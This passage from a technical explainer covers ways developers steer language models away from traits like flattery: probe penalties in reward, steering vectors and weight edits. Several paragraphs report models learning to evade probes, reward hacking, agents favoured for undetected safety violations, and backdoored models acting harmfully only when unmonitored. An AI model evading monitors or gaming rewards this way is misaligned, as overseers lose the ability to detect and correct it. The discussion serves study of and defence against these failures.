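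Unlike the KL penalty, the second term gives different losses to two models that write the same text but compute it differently, so a hidden change in how the model represents ordinary conversation raises the loss. The first term is less specific, because any activation perpendicular to the old one satisfies it, whichever variables have changed. Training of this kind may also leave the unwanted ability in place, because steering still overcame the training in the Llama model that Mishra and colleagues tested.

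To adapt the loss to flattery, a developer could use flattering replies as x⁻ and warm but frank replies as x⁺, so that the second term would protect warmth. If x⁺ contained only cold replies, that term would protect cold replies instead of warm ones, so the loss still depends on examples that separate flattery from warmth. Concept ablation and preventative steering, which also intervene on activations during training, need a direction for the unwanted trait instead of these examples.

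### Satisfying the probe without losing the trait

In reinforcement learning, the internal term can be the probability that a linear probe gives to a trait. The developer subtracts it from the reward R, which already includes the KL penalty:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λσ(w·h + b)

The vector w and the number b come from labelled examples of the trait, h is the average activation over the response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If w·h + b falls from 2 to −2, the probe's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and with λ at 1 the reward rises by 0.76. Once the probe exists, scoring a response takes almost no extra compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, and presents probes that detect it in real time.

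The danger is that training changes the activations the probe reads without changing the trait. Suppose a model's tendency to flatter is h₁ + h₂ and the probe computes σ(h₁ − 1.5). At first the activation (h₁, h₂) is (3, 0), so flattery is 3 and the probe gives 0.82. Training could move the activation to (0, 0), which removes the flattery, or to (0, 3), which preserves it. The probe gives 0.18 in both cases. If users reward flattery, training will favour (0, 3).

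How easily a model learns to evade a probe depends on how the probe enters training. If the probe is part of a differentiable loss, gradient descent changes the model in whatever way lowers the probe's score fastest, which may be to move the trait out of the probe's direction. In reinforcement learning, the score is a number attached to a finished response, so training has to come across activations that evade the probe before it can reward them. That makes evasion harder but not impossible. In 2025, Gupta and Jenner used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to evade probes while keeping their behaviour. Probes that scored each token separately were easy to evade, while probes that took the highest score in a response, or weighted the tokens by attention, resisted evasion. Because the training deliberately rewarded evasion, the experiment doesn't show how often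 it would arise by accident.

Most of the newest evidence concerns monitors in general, including those that read text. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If a violation brings an extra reward g, the monitor catches it with probability d, and the penalty is P, then violating pays whenever

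g > dP

If a violation gains the agent g = 0.4 and the penalty for being caught is P = 1, a monitor that catches half of all violations makes each one lose 0.1 on average. If training teaches the agent to get caught only 20% of the time, each violation gains 0.2 on average, so more training can make the agent less safe. The same inequality applies to a probe, with d as the chance that the probe detects a violation.

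*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called GRAFT. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, GRAFT sends the resulting weight changes to a separate set of parameters instead of penalizing the model. The developer deletes these parameters after training. This can remove even hacks that the monitor misses, while the model still learns the task. So far, Hu, Ward and colleagues have shown this only with small models and simple monitors.

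Damage from training against a monitor may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a model's written reasoning for carrying information about its eventual output. This stage uses no monitor or labels. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor. In models without such damage, it also helped probes predict unsafe responses.

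A developer who trains against a flattery probe can check for evasion by training a new probe on the finished model's activations. If the new probe separates flattering from frank replies in the developer's test set as easily as before, the model still represents the distinction. A model can represent flattery without producing it, so the developer also needs to test the replies themselves, preferably with questions not used in training.

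### A weight edit that works like a steering vector

An edit to a small model in November 2026 shows that changing weights differs little from steering activations. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model, better at mathematics without ordinary training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as a language model reading and writing weights directly.

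ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit amounts to activation steering with a strength that depends on context. Astra had noticed that Qwen often got stuck in loops while reasoning. It wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, used them to compute a direction for looping, and built that direction into the output matrices of some MLP layers. In general, if W is such a matrix and a is the vector of neuron activations that it multiplies, adding the product of two vectors to W gives

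(W + dsᵀ)a = Wa + (s·a)d

The layer's ordinary output is Wa, and the edit adds the steering vector d with strength s·a. A token with s·a = 0.5 gets half of d, and one with s·a = 2 gets twice d. Learning a better s improved the results further. Computing d from Astra's synthetic texts also worked substantially better than computing it from Qwen's real output. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* had already found that a push depending linearly on the activations beats a fixed vector when steering requires a complex change, but needs more data for simple changes.

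In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned Qwen on its own correct answers, using a loss that contained only text, and gradient descent arrived at a steering vector. Syed changed only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, and 50 training examples were enough. The changes were concentrated where the activations are nearly constant, which makes s·a nearly constant too, so the edit adds almost the same vector every time. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model worked as well as a weight edit confined to those places.

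The two edits complement each other. In Syed's test, at the longer limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% alone and 62.2% when combined with Syed's edit at half strength.

The edit reduced looping much more than it improved mathematical ability. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the original model hit the token limit on 93% of the problems and the edited one on 33.1%. The unedited model already scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. These results are consistent with a fairly specific effect on looping, but the published tests don't show what else the edit changed inside Qwen.

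Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra had more to work with than the weights, since it also wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Finding the variable to change may be harder than changing it. In another experiment, Astra had to pick out a sycophantic version of Gemma. It failed when it could analyse the weights with code but not run the model, and succeeded in all three attempts once it could see attention patterns.

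Developers can also steer in the space of weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning two copies of a model on narrow data, one to show a behaviour and one to show its opposite, and then computing

θ ← θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ is the original model's weights, θ₊ and θ₋ are those of the two copies, and k sets the strength. Anything that both copies learned equally, such as the format of the data, cancels out. The method can change sycophancy and often generalizes further than activation steering, although it requires two training runs.

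### What the direct methods cost

Direct methods need more access than prompts, and they replace human comparisons with other work.

| Tool | Access | Data | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text only | None, or a few examples | Wording |
| SFT | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Example responses | Learning rate, length of training |
| RLHF | Weights | Comparisons by people or an AI judge | β, and the training settings |
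| Steering vector | Activations while the model runs | Texts with and without the property | Layer, tokens, strength |
| Training with an internal term | Weights and activations | Labelled texts for a probe, or texts to change and to preserve | Layer, weight of each term, and the training settings |

Most users of the leading commercial models can't steer them, because the developers don't let outsiders read or change activations. For those with access, steering takes slightly less computation than prompting because, as *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) notes, a vector takes up no room in the prompt. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the vector restores the original model.

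Contrast examples are usually easy to get, because a language model can write them, but using too few can cause problems. In a test with a vegan persona, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that vectors made from more examples still worked at higher steering strengths. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* studied models trained to choose harmful options only when nobody was monitoring them, and found that a vector optimized on one prompt could make them choose harmful options under monitoring as well. But a single example can't separate correlated variables, so such a vector needs especially wide testing.

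Sometimes the contrast needed to compute the right direction is unavailable. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a direction computed from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

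Choosing the layer and strength takes repeated testing. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice answer takes only one token, whereas errors can build up over a long reply. A developer who tunes a flattery vector on multiple-choice scores may therefore choose a strength that ruins the chatbot's conversation.
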